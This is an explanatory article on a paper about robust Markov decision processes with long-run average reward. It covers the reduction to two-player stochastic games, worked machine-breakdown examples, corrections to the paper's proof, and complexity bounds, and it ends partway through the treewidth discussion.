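# Solving Long-Run Average Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes via Stochastic Games (Chatterjee, Goharshady, Karrabi, Novotný and Žikelić, IJCAI 2024)

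## Stating the problem: planning when the probabilities are uncertain

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of planning when actions have random outcomes. At each step a decision-maker, the agent, sees the current state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward. The system then moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Classical methods for solving an MDP assume those probabilities are known exactly. A robust MDP instead allows a set of candidate distributions, and the task is to find the plan with the best worst-case reward over that set.

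In *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (2023, presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2024), Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues study robust MDPs in which the goal is to maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited time. They consider robust MDPs because people estimate transition probabilities from data, and those estimates contain errors. They prove that, for a broad class of sets of possible transition probabilities, the problem is equivalent to a finite two-player game. They use this equivalence to bound the problem's difficulty and to build an algorithm called Robust Polytopic Policy Iteration (RPPI).

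### The model

Formally, an MDP has five parts, written $(S, A, \delta, r, s_0)$. The states form a finite set $S$, the actions form a finite set $A$, and the process starts in state $s_0$. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $r(s,a)$, and $\delta(s,a)$ is the probability distribution of the next state. A policy $\sigma$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps the whole history of states and actions to a probability distribution over actions. A policy is pure if it never randomises and positional if it depends only on the current state, so a pure positional policy is a table with one action per state.

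A robust MDP is a tuple $(S, A, \mathcal{P}, r, s_0)$, in which an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition functions replaces the single $\delta$. The environment follows a second policy $\pi$, which selects an element of $\mathcal{P}$ at every step based on the history and the agent's latest action. Treating the environment as an opponent is a way to compute the worst case and doesn't assume that it is actually hostile.

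Chatterjee and colleagues restrict $\mathcal{P}$ in two ways. It has to be (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that it is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a) \in S \times A} \mathcal{P}_{(s,a)}$$

The environment's choice at one pair then does not restrict its choice at any other. The model must also be polytopic, meaning that each $\mathcal{P}_{(s,a)}$ is the convex hull of finitely many distributions, called its vertices. With two possible next states, such a set is a line segment, and with three it is normally a polygon.

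The paper scores a trajectory $\tau = s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ in one of two ways, by its long-run average reward or by its discounted reward with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{LimAvg}(\tau) = \liminf_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N+1} \sum_{i=0}^{N} r(s_i, a_i), \qquad \mathrm{Disc}_\gamma(\tau) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, r(s_i, a_i)$$

The definition uses the lower limit because a running average may not converge. A policy that alternates between two actions for longer and longer stretches can make the average oscillate forever. The lower limit is then the lowest value that the average keeps approaching.

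Write $Val(\mathcal{M}, \sigma, \pi)$ for the expected payoff in the robust MDP $\mathcal{M}$ when the agent follows $\sigma$ and the environment follows $\pi$. The value of the model is

$$Val^*(\mathcal{M}) = \sup_{\sigma} \inf_{\pi} Val(\mathcal{M}, \sigma, \pi)$$

The agent first commits to a policy, and the environment then responds in the way that minimizes that policy's payoff. A policy is optimal if its payoff against the worst response equals the optimal value $Val^*(\mathcal{M})$. Solving the robust MDP means computing this value and an optimal policy.

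### A machine that can break down

Suppose a machine has two states, working and broken. In the working state, the operator can run it fast, for a reward of 10 per step, or slow, for a reward of 7. Either way, it breaks down during the step with probability $b$. In the broken state, the only action is repair, which gives no reward and succeeds with probability 0.5 per attempt.

The operator estimates that $b$ is 0.125 at fast speed, but has little data and is sure only that $b$ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. At slow speed, the estimate is 0.1 and the range is 0.05 to 0.125. Each range is a segment with two vertices, so this is a polytopic robust MDP.

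To get the long-run average, cut the machine's life into cycles that start each time it is in the working state. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the identity that does the work: for a process that keeps coming back to a state, the average reward equals the expected reward in one cycle divided by the expected length of the cycle. A cycle here earns $r$ in its first step. With probability $b$ a breakdown follows, and repair then takes two steps on average, so the expected length is $1 + 2b$ and

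$$\text{average} = \frac{r}{1 + 2b} = r \cdot \frac{0.5}{0.5 + b}$$

| Plan | Reward while working | Average by the estimates | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 8 | 5 | 8.33 |
| Slow | 7 | 5.83 | 5.6 | 6.36 |

Running fast is best under the nominal model, which treats the point estimates as true. Under the robust model, running slow is best, because the average falls as $b$ rises, so the environment picks the top of each range. Mixing the speeds does not help, since an operator who tosses a fair coin at each working step can guarantee an average of only 5.23.

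A robust plan guarantees a minimum average reward as long as the true probabilities lie in the ranges. An operator with fixed costs of 5.5 per step will therefore stay solvent at slow speed, but may go under at fast speed, even though the fast plan was expected to earn 8. If the estimates are right, running slowly earns 2.17 less per step than running fast. If fast running is as bad as it can be, running slowly earns between 0.6 and 1.36 more. On those figures alone, many operators would reasonably run fast. The case for the robust plan depends on losses that the rewards leave out, such as bankruptcy or injury, or on the operator having no cheap way to try a plan and withdraw it.

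That last condition is common. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) name medical care, agriculture and robotics as fields where people must often plan from logged data because experiments cost too much. They point out that a trustworthy lower bound on the return is useful even when it is disappointing, since it can keep a bad policy from being deployed or justify collecting more data. Planning from estimated probabilities is difficult because, as Grand-Clément (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the return depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that does well at the estimate may do badly at probabilities close to it.

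### Building the set from data

The quality of a robust plan depends on its uncertainty set. This set usually contains every distribution within some distance $\psi$ of the observed frequencies $\bar{p}$. The distance is often measured in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities, and the resulting L1 ball is a polytope. Sets that put an interval around each probability are also polytopes, as are "contamination" sets, which mix the estimate in a fixed proportion with an arbitrary distribution. Balls in Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of distance between distributions, have curved boundaries and so are not polytopes.

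The radius comes from a concentration inequality. For $n$ independent samples of a transition with $k$ possible successors, Petrik and Russell prove

$$\Pr\left( \lVert \bar{p} - p^* \rVert_1 \ge \psi \right) \le (2^k - 2)\, e^{-\psi^2 n / 2}$$

where $p^*$ is the true distribution. Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerated error $\alpha$ and solving for the radius gives

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{2^k - 2}{\alpha}}$$

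With 3 successors, 1,000 samples and 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$) the radius is about 0.098, which lets the environment shift about 0.049 of probability from one successor to another. That covers a single state-action pair. To cover all pairs at once one multiplies the fraction inside the logarithm by the number of pairs, and with six pairs the radius grows to 0.115. The number of successors matters more: at 100 of them, with the same 1,000 samples and a single pair, it is 0.38. (Anyone copying the formula from the paper should know that the second display of the lemma prints its last inequality the wrong way round.)

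When the uncertainty set is built from data, the robust plan can depend on how much data the operator has collected as well as on how the machine behaves. Suppose the operator runs the machine fast for 16 steps and sees 2 breakdowns. The estimated breakdown probability is 0.125, but the 95% set extends up to $b = 0.46$. Fast running then guarantees an average reward of only 5.18, so slow running, which guarantees 5.6, is the robust plan. After 32 steps and 4 breakdowns, the estimate is the same, but the set extends only to 0.365. Fast running now guarantees 5.78 and becomes the robust plan.

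If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, the policy achieves at least its worst-case return with probability at least 95%, a result Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. This holds because the worst-case return is the minimum over every model in the set. If the true model is outside the set, the guarantee does not apply. For example, if running slowly actually breaks the machine with probability 0.3, the average reward is 4.38, well below the "guaranteed" 5.6.

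The concentration bound controls only sampling error. It assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it does not cover errors from using logs of a newer machine or a cooler workshop, or from a failure mode that the states do not represent. Drift after the uncertainty set is built is less of a concern, because the environment may choose new transition probabilities at every step and the guarantee covers any change that stays inside the set.

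Sets of this kind can also be too large. In simulations with a 95% target, Petrik and Russell found that the guaranteed return exceeded the true return in 0% of cases, although the target allows 5%. Their explanation is that a confidence region gives a guarantee for every policy and value function at once, when only the computed policy needs one. With their own, smaller sets, the rate was 5% in a one-step test but still 0% in full MDPs. Planning with the mean estimate gave the tightest predictions but no meaningful safety guarantee. All these tests used discounted or one-step returns, so they are weak evidence of how conservative the sets would be under the long-run average.

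### What rectangularity costs

Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the environment can minimise at each state-action pair separately, which makes the problem tractable. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, only (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular uncertainty sets allow a solution through a fixed-point equation. In s-rectangular sets, choices are independent across states but may be linked across the actions within a state. Grand-Clément shows that, for general convex sets, even computing the worst-case discounted return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

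Ou and Bi (2024) note in their review of the field, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, that (s,a)-rectangular models are pessimistic. Suppose that the machine's repair is uncertain too, and that its faults are either all minor or all serious. Minor faults are frequent and quick to fix, with $b = 0.125$ at slow speed and repair succeeding with probability 0.5. Serious faults are rare and slow to fix, with $b = 0.05$ and repair succeeding with probability 0.25. Running slowly earns an average of 5.6 if the faults are minor and 5.83 if they are serious. An (s,a)-rectangular model gives a worst case of 4.67, because it lets the environment combine frequent breakdowns with slow repairs, even though neither kind of fault has both.

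In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, rectangularity also removes the benefit of learning. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. The agent does not know which action leads to which state, but the arrangement is fixed. An agent with memory can try one action, see where it leads and choose the good one from then on, for a long-run average of 1/2. The best policy without memory tosses a coin at each visit and averages 1/4. If the modeller treats the two actions as independent, as rectangularity requires, the environment may send both to the bad state at every visit, and the guaranteed average is 0.

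*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the looser s-rectangular and non-rectangular models as less conservative than (s,a)-rectangular ones, but harder to solve. In the discounted case, moving to s-rectangular sets adds little difficulty. A survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lists policy evaluation as still polynomial when these sets are convex, although the best policy may have to randomise.

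When actions share a parameter, however, the value can depend on what the environment observes. Suilen and colleagues give a small model whose value is 55 if the environment observes the agent's latest action before choosing, and 75 if it does not. Chatterjee and colleagues show that in the (s,a)-rectangular polytopic setting, it makes no difference whether the environment fixes its choice for each state-action pair permanently, varies it with time or adapts it to the whole history.

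### What the long-run average leaves out

The remaining choice is the criterion. A long-run average suits a system that runs indefinitely, but no finite stretch of losses affects it. If the machine stands idle for its first million steps and then runs slow forever, its average is the same as if it had run slow from the beginning. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that "long-run optimality alone does not address transient performance". An operator who could not survive a bad first year needs a further constraint or a different criterion.

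Suppose instead that a breakdown destroys the machine permanently, that running it pays 10 per step, and that $b$ is only 0.001. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted reward is 910, which is 9% less than the 1,000 for a machine that never fails. The long-run average is 0, because the machine is certain to fail eventually and earns nothing afterwards. The average is also 0 at $b = 0.5$. A weakness of the long-run average is therefore that it doesn't distinguish a plan under which the machine lasts 1,000 steps on average from one under which it lasts two.

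The possibility of permanent failure can also make a model harder to solve. A model is unichain if under every policy the process ends up in a single recurrent set of states, and multichain if it can end up in different ones. The original machine is unichain, since repair always brings it back. Frozen Lake, one of the paper's test problems, is multichain: an agent crosses a slippery grid, and if it falls into a hole it stays there forever. As *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) notes, the robust average reward in a unichain model is the same for every starting state, which makes the mathematics much simpler. But a planner cannot assume that a model is unichain if the process could get permanently stuck in one place when another was available.

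### What earlier methods could not do

Chatterjee and colleagues object that the most general algorithm available in 2023, by Wang and colleagues, required a unichain model, although it accepted any compact uncertainty set. The other algorithms for long-run average reward did not need that assumption but worked only for interval or L1 sets. Chatterjee and colleagues knew of no method for multichain models whose uncertainty sets are general polytopes.

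No one had given an upper bound on the problem's computational complexity either, so a user could not tell whether a program was slow because the algorithm was poor or because the problem was hard.

The last gap was that only value iteration was available for long-run average reward with uncertainty sets other than intervals and L1 balls. Value iteration repeatedly updates an estimate of what each state is worth, while policy iteration evaluates a complete policy, improves it and repeats until nothing changes. Policy iteration tends to need fewer rounds in ordinary MDPs, stochastic games and discounted robust MDPs. Suilen and colleagues also report a preference for policy iteration in robust models, on the grounds that it solves fewer of the inner minimisation problems, but they note that a thorough experimental comparison was still missing.

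## Turning the robust problem into a two-player game

A robust MDP resembles a game between the agent and the environment. Chatterjee and colleagues convert any (s,a)-rectangular polytopic robust MDP into a finite turn-based stochastic game with the same value, and an optimal policy for the game is also optimal in the robust MDP. Mathematicians have studied such games since the 1950s, so existing theorems and algorithms for them can be applied to robust planning.

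### Turn-based stochastic games

A turn-based stochastic game has finitely many states and actions, and each state belongs to one of two players, Max or Min. The owner of the current state picks an action, which earns a reward, and the game moves to a random next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Max tries to maximize the long-run average reward, and Min tries to minimize it. If Min owned no states, the game would be an ordinary MDP.

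Both players may randomise and may use the whole history. The central theorem, pure positional determinacy, says that they gain nothing by it:

$$\sup_{\sigma} \inf_{\pi} g(\sigma, \pi) = \inf_{\pi} \sup_{\sigma} g(\sigma, \pi) = \max_{\sigma \in D_{\max}} \min_{\pi \in D_{\min}} g(\sigma, \pi)$$

Here $g(\sigma, \pi)$ is the expected payoff when Max follows $\sigma$ and Min follows $\pi$, and $D_{\max}$ and $D_{\min}$ are the players' finite sets of pure positional policies. The first equality means that the value is the same whichever player commits to a policy first. The second means that each player has an optimal policy that is pure and positional. Chatterjee and colleagues credit the theorem for the long-run average to Gillette (1957) and to Liggett and Lippman (1969).

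### Why a continuum of choices is a problem

The environment of a robust MDP does not fit this definition, because a player in a finite game picks from a finite set of moves. When the operator runs the machine fast, the environment may pick any breakdown probability between 0.1 and 0.5. Grand-Clément notes that this is not a problem for discounted rewards, because determinacy holds whenever the sets of moves are compact (closed and bounded). For the long-run average, the classical theorem requires finite sets of moves, and with a continuum there can be no choice that is worst for the operator.

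Suppose a process waits in a state with a reward of 1 per step. At each step, the environment moves it with probability $x$ to a state where the reward is 0 forever, and with probability $y$ to a state where the reward is 1 forever, where $x$ is at most 0.5 and $y$ lies between $x^2$ and 0.25. If $x$ is fixed and positive, the process eventually leaves the waiting state, and the expected average reward is $y/(x+y)$. Its minimum is $x/(1+x)$, at $y = x^2$. The environment can bring the average arbitrarily close to 0 by choosing a small $x$, but it can't reach 0, because the average is 1 when $x = 0$.

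The curved boundary $y = x^2$ causes this difficulty. A polytope has finitely many vertices, and the environment only needs to choose among them.

### Building the game

Each step of the robust MDP becomes two moves in the game, one by Max and one by Min.

- Max owns a copy of every original state $s$, and Min owns one state for every state-action pair $(s,a)$.
- In state $s$, Max picks an action $a$. The move earns $2r(s,a)$ and leads to $(s,a)$ with certainty.
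- In state $(s,a)$, Min picks a vertex $v$ of the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}_{(s,a)}$. The move earns 0 and leads to $s'$ with probability $v(s')$.
- The game starts in the original initial state.

The doubling keeps the averages equal, since $n$ steps of the robust MDP take $2n$ moves in the game. Min moves after Max because the environment chooses after seeing the agent's latest action.

For the machine, Max owns the states "working" and "broken", and Min owns three states, one after each of the actions fast, slow and repair. Min has five vertex moves: $b = 0.1$ or $0.5$ after fast, $b = 0.05$ or $0.125$ after slow, and a single move after repair, because the success probability of repair is fixed at 0.5. Max's moves earn 20 for fast, 14 for slow and 0 for repair.

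To check the construction, suppose Max runs slow and Min answers with a breakdown probability of 0.125. A cycle from "working" back to "working" begins with two moves that earn 14 in total. A breakdown follows with probability 0.125, and repair then takes two attempts on average, or four moves. The expected length is $2 + 0.125 \times 4 = 2.5$ moves, so the average is $14/2.5 = 5.6$, the same as in the robust MDP. Without doubling the rewards, the average would be 2.8.

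Max has two pure positional policies in this game and Min has four, so the whole contest fits in a table of averages:

| Min's $b$ after fast | Min's $b$ after slow | Max runs fast | Max runs slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 8.33 | 6.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 8.33 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 | 6.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 5 | 5.6 |

If Max commits first, running slow guarantees 5.6 and running fast only 5. If Min commits first, its best policy is in the bottom row, which limits Max to 5.6. These values are equal, as determinacy requires. Min's choice after fast matters even though an optimal Max never runs fast, because if Min chose 0.1 there, Max would switch to running fast and earn 8.33.

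### Why the two values agree

The proof uses the fact that any point $p$ of a polytope is a weighted average of the vertices, $p = \sum_v \lambda_v v$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If Min picks each vertex $v$ with probability $\lambda_v$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_v \lambda_v v(s') = p(s')$, as if Min had picked $p$ itself. For instance, a breakdown probability of 0.3 after fast running is equivalent to a fair coin toss between 0.1 and 0.5.

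Any agent policy $\sigma$ and environment policy $\pi$ in the robust MDP therefore translate into strategies in the game. Max acts as $\sigma$ would after the same states and actions, ignoring Min's past moves, and Min randomises over vertices $v$ with weights $\lambda_v$ that reproduce the point $p$ that $\pi$ chooses. By induction, every finite history of states and actions has the same probability in both models. When action $a$ and next state $s'$ extend a history $h$, its probability is multiplied by $\sigma(a \mid h)\, p(s')$ in the robust MDP and by $\sigma(a \mid h) \sum_v \lambda_v v(s')$ in the game, and these factors are equal.

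The probabilities of finite histories determine the distribution over infinite histories, so this distribution is also the same in both models. Along matching histories, the rewards are $r_0, r_1, \ldots$ in the robust MDP and $2r_0, 0, 2r_1, 0, \ldots$ in the game, and the running averages of these sequences have the same lower limit. The translated policies therefore have the same expected payoff as the originals.

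Let $w$ be the value of the game, and let $\sigma^*$ and $\pi^*$ be optimal pure positional policies for Max and Min. If the agent uses $\sigma^*$ in the robust MDP, it earns at least $w$, because every environment policy translates into a policy for Min and $\sigma^*$ earns at least $w$ against all of those. If the environment uses $\pi^*$, which fixes one vertex for each state-action pair, the agent earns at most $w$, because every agent policy translates into a policy for Max and none of those earns more than $w$ against $\pi^*$. The robust MDP therefore has value $w$, and $\sigma^*$ is an optimal policy for it.

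The same argument shows why the environment gains nothing from adapting. The fixed policy $\pi^*$ already limits the agent to at most $w$, and $\sigma^*$ guarantees the agent at least $w$ even if the environment reacts to the whole history.

Without rectangularity, the environment can gain by changing its choice over time. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, a process moves between two states and earns a reward of 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The environment picks the probability $\lambda$ that the process goes to the first state next, and $\lambda$ must be the same in both states. If $\lambda$ is fixed, the process stays in the same state at least half the time, so its long-run average reward is at least 1/2. If the environment alternates between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, it can make the process switch states at every step, which reduces the average to 0.

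Grand-Clément also points out that the players of a stochastic game know more than the two sides of a robust MDP, because they can see which vertices Min picked in the past. This extra information doesn't matter here because both players have optimal positional policies, which don't use memory.

### Loose steps in the printed proof

The theorem is correct, but several steps of the proof in the 2024 paper's appendix need repair. Chatterjee and colleagues treat the environment's chosen distribution as if it were already a mix of vertices. One point can have many such mixes. For example, the centre of a square is the midpoint of either diagonal. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) solve this by fixing one mix for each point in advance, in a more careful version of the proof in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*.

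The agent's pure positional policies in the two models correspond one to one, but the environment's do so only if they always choose vertices. After fast running, for example, a positional environment policy may fix any $b$ between 0.1 and 0.5, while Min has only two moves. The appendix states the correspondence without this restriction, but the restricted version is enough for the proof.

The last step of the appendix shows that playing $\sigma^*$ against $\pi^*$ in the robust MDP gives a long-run average reward of $w$. The proof also requires that $\sigma^*$ guarantee at least $w$ against every other environment policy, which follows directly from the translation of policies.

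Chatterjee and colleagues' most instructive slip is to conclude from the dominated convergence theorem, a standard result about when limits and expectations can be swapped, that it is enough for the expected average over the first $N$ steps to agree for every $N$. This is not enough when the averages do not converge. Suppose a coin toss decides between two reward sequences. One alternates blocks of 1s and 0s with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the other swaps the 1s and 0s. The expected average is 1/2 at every $N$, just as it is for a constant reward of 1/2. But the running average of either sequence keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the expected lower limit is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the constant reward. This mismatch cannot occur if the distributions over histories are equal, and the appendix does contain the argument that they are.

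### How large the game is

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the game's size is linear in the size of the robust MDP and that constructing it takes linear time. Both results assume that the input lists every vertex of every uncertainty set, but uncertainty sets are rarely stored that way. An interval set, for example, is usually specified by a lower and an upper bound for each successor, and it can have exponentially many vertices.

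Take a state-action pair with 20 possible successors, each with a probability between 0 and 0.1. Forty numbers describe this set. At a vertex, at most one probability can lie strictly between its bounds, and since the probabilities add up to 1, exactly ten of them must equal 0.1 and the other ten 0. The number of vertices is therefore

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

for a single state-action pair. With 30 successors and an upper bound of 1/15 it is about 155 million.

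Other common sets have far fewer vertices. A contamination set has one for each successor on which the arbitrary distribution can put all its probability. An L1 ball of radius $\psi$ around an estimate with $k$ successors has $k(k-1)$ vertices, provided that every estimated probability is at least $\psi/2$, because each vertex is reached by moving $\psi/2$ of probability from one successor to another. With 20 successors, there are 380 vertices. Writing out the game is therefore practical for contamination sets and most L1 balls, but interval sets with many successors need a solver that finds Min's best vertex without listing the others.

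The uncertainty set need not be convex, as long as it contains all the vertices of its convex hull. If the operator knows that the machine has one of two types of bearing, with $b = 0.1$ or $b = 0.5$ at fast speed and nothing in between, the game and the optimal policy stay the same.

### Discounted rewards

The construction also works for discounted rewards if the discounting is adjusted. Each original step takes two moves in the game, so applying the original discount factor at every move would discount twice as fast as it should. For the machine with $\gamma = 0.99$, the robust value from the working state is about 562, but a game that applied 0.99 at every move, without doubling the rewards, would give about 284.

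One could use $\sqrt{\gamma}$ per move instead, but the square root of 0.99 is irrational, which is awkward for exact algorithms and complexity results. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore do not double the rewards and discount only at every second move. They cite earlier work showing that such games have the same complexity as ordinary discounted games and can be solved by the same algorithms. Latha and colleagues restrict their discounted result to discount factors that are squares of rationals, such as 0.81, so it does not directly cover $\gamma = 0.99$.

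### What was known before, and what a later paper adds

The idea of the game predates the proof. Grand-Clément traces the link with games to the first paper on robust MDPs, by Satia and Lave in 1973. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), working concurrently with Chatterjee and colleagues, describe the same construction in *Beyond discounted returns* and find earlier descriptions in papers by Iyengar, by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and by Goyal and Grand-Clément. Goyal and Grand-Clément had also proved, without using a game, that both sides have optimal pure positional policies.

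Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that others had mentioned the connection informally. They claim that their formal proof and their bound on the game's size are new. The bound matters for reusing game algorithms, since even a fast algorithm would be of little help if the translation made the problem enormously larger.

Latha and colleagues, who include one author of the 2024 paper, extend the equivalence in three directions. They show that the translation preserves the payoff's whole probability distribution, up to a constant factor, as well as its mean, so the game can also be used to compare policies by any risk measure that depends only on that distribution. Suppose one policy leads to a permanent average of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another gives 5 for certain. Their expected payoffs are equal, but a planner who cares about bad outcomes could compare the mean over the worst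 half of outcomes, which is 0 for the first policy and 5 for the second.

The game gives the reward $r$ on Min's move, so the reward can depend on the next state. The reward is not doubled, so the long-run average in the game is half that in the robust MDP. For expected payoffs, multiplying the result by 2 corrects this. For a criterion that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, the weight on the variance in the game must also be twice the weight in the robust MDP.

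They also allow both sides to have only partial information about the state. They prove the converse as well, that every game in which the players strictly alternate can be rewritten as a robust MDP. Each of Min's states becomes a state where the agent has a single dummy action, and the convex hull of Min's options becomes the uncertainty set. A tag on the next state records which option Min took, so that different mixes of options always give different distributions. The converse implies that robust MDPs are at least as hard to solve as a well-known class of games, a result the 2024 paper had not shown.

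### Uncertainty sets that the theorem does not cover

Chatterjee and colleagues left non-rectangular and non-polytopic uncertainty sets to future work, and Latha and colleagues still list going beyond (s,a)-rectangular sets as an open direction. The s-rectangular case is partly understood. Grand-Clément explains that the robust MDP then corresponds to a game in which both players move at the same time. If rewards are discounted and the sets are convex and compact, both players still have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. For the long-run average, a theorem of Mertens and Neyman guarantees that a finite game of this kind has a value, but the players may need to remember each other's past moves to get close to it. The environment in a robust MDP does not have that information, so the theorem does not apply directly.

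Factor models are easier. The transition probabilities at every state-action pair in such a model are a known mix of a few uncertain distributions, called factors, which many pairs share. If rewards do not depend on the next state, one can add a state for each factor and let the environment choose the factor's distribution there, which makes the enlarged model (s,a)-rectangular. Grand-Clément proves this for discounted rewards. With doubled rewards, the same construction works for the long-run average when the factor sets are polytopes, because the agent's optimal positional policy can ignore the added states. However, Grand-Clément also shows that, in the discounted case, a factor model gives the same guarantees as the (s,a)-rectangular set around it, so linking the pairs through shared factors does not make the plan less pessimistic. If rewards depend on the next state, even evaluating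 one fixed policy is NP-hard with a single factor.

Grand-Clément reports that when the sets have curved boundaries but are compact, the agent still has an optimal pure positional policy, although the environment may have no worst choice, as in the example of the haven and the dead end. This result narrows the search for a policy but does not provide a finite game to solve. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest replacing a curved set with an approximating polytope. A polytope that contains the whole set gives a valid lower bound on the value, but under the long-run average the bound can be useless. Suppose a machine earns 10 per step, and a Kullback-Leibler ball rules out a breakdown that would destroy it. If the polytope allows that breakdown with a probability of one in a million at each step, the guaranteed average falls from 10 to 0.

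## How hard the problem is to solve

The agent has finitely many pure positional policies, so a planner could in principle try them all, but with 50 states and 3 actions in each there are $3^{50}$ policies, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. Complexity theorists study whether a much faster method exists, and they measure speed by how the running time grows with the length of the input.

### The threshold question

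Complexity classes are defined for yes-or-no questions, so Chatterjee and colleagues ask whether the value of a robust MDP is at least a given number $v$. Repeating the question with different choices of $v$ approximates the value itself, because each answer can halve the range in which it lies. The machine's value is between 0 and 10, so twenty answers locate it to within 0.00001.

A question is in the class P if some algorithm always answers it in polynomial time. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. The threshold question is in both NP and coNP.

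The certificate for a "yes" is a pure positional policy for the agent. Once that policy is fixed, only the environment has choices left, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. Linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear inequalities, solves this MDP in polynomial time and gives the policy's worst case. The certificate for a "no" is a policy for the environment that picks one vertex for each state-action pair, and linear programming finds the most the agent can earn against it. Determinacy guarantees that one of these certificates exists.

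Take the question whether the machine's operator can guarantee 5.7. The answer is no, and the certificate is a breakdown probability of 0.5 after fast and 0.125 after slow. To check it, find the smallest $g$ for which some number $h$ satisfies

$$g \ge 10 + 0.5h, \qquad g \ge 7 + 0.125h, \qquad g + h \ge 0.5h$$

There is one inequality each for fast, slow and repair. The number $h$ measures how much better it is to start broken than to start working, and it is negative because starting broken is worse. In each inequality, a step's expected reward plus the expected change in this relative value is at most $g$. Over a long run the changes cancel out, so no policy can average more than $g$. The solution is $g = 5.6$ and $h = -11.2$. No smaller $g$ works, because adding a quarter of the repair inequality to the slow one gives $1.25g \ge 7$. In a multichain model the program needs a separate $g$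 for each state.

The problem is in both NP and coNP, which suggests that it is not NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). If an NP-hard problem were in coNP, every problem in NP would have short certificates for "no" answers as well as "yes" answers, which most researchers doubt. Membership in both classes shows that a correct policy is easy to check, but it does not show that the problem is in P, because finding such a policy could still be hard.

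### The sub-exponential bound

Chatterjee and colleagues derive their first running time from simple stochastic games, which Condon introduced in 1992. In such a game Max tries to reach a target state, Min tries to prevent it, and coin tosses decide some of the moves. Andersson and Miltersen (2009) proved that an algorithm for these games also solves turn-based games with long-run average or discounted payoffs, with only polynomial extra work. Ludwig (1995) had already found a randomised algorithm for simple stochastic games. Combining the two results, Chatterjee and colleagues state an expected running time of

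$$O\left(2^{\sqrt{|S|}} \cdot \mathrm{poly}(|\mathcal{M}|)\right)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states in the robust MDP and $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the length of its description. Ludwig's exponent depends on whichever player has fewer states, so the many states that the translation gives to Min do not raise it.

This formula is too optimistic in two ways. According to Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, Ludwig's bound is $e^{O(\sqrt{n})}$, with an unstated constant in the exponent, and it covers only games where the player has exactly two actions in each of its $n$ states. Gärtner later showed that the expected number of steps in such games is at most $e^{2\sqrt{n}}$. For 100 states, this is about 485 million, whereas $2^{\sqrt{100}}$ is 1,024.

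A choice among $k$ actions can be split into $k-1$ two-way choices, but each split adds states. In the contamination model that Chatterjee and colleagues use as a test, $n$ states have $n+10$ actions each. With $n = 100$, splitting produces 10,900 two-way choices. The square root of that is 104, which is more than the original number of states, so the bound is no longer sub-exponential. Zwick avoids the splitting. If Max has $n$ states and $m \ge 2n$ actions in total, the expected running time is

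$$e^{O\left(\sqrt{n \ln(m/n)}\right)}$$

and in the same example the square root is only 21.7. The problem therefore does have a sub-exponential algorithm, as Chatterjee and colleagues concluded, but with more than two actions per state the exponent has an extra logarithmic factor.

The algorithm behind this bound, Random-Action-Removal, starts from any policy for Max. It deletes a random action that the policy does not use and solves the smaller game recursively. If restoring the deleted action would not improve the result, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it switches to that action and starts again on the whole game. In the machine example, the algorithm starts from fast, deletes slow and gets a guarantee of 5. Slow would raise this to 5.6, so the algorithm switches to slow, deletes fast, finds that restoring fast would not help, and stops. The bound depends on the random choice of action.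 As of July 2026, the fastest known deterministic algorithms took exponential time, even with two actions per state.

### Models shaped like trees

The second running time applies to models whose transition graph resembles a tree. A tree decomposition groups the states into overlapping sets, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Any two states joined by a transition must share a bag, and the bags containing a given state must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any decomposition. A tree has treewidth 1, a 10-by-10 grid has treewidth 10, and a graph with a transition between every pair of its $n$ states has treewidth $n-1$.

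To get a decomposition of the game, Chatterjee and colleagues add to each bag the state-action pairs of its states. If the robust MDP has treewidth $t$ and $m$ actions, a bag of $t+1$ states grows to at most $(t+1)(m+1)$ members, so the game's treewidth is at most

$$(t+1)(m+1) - 1$$

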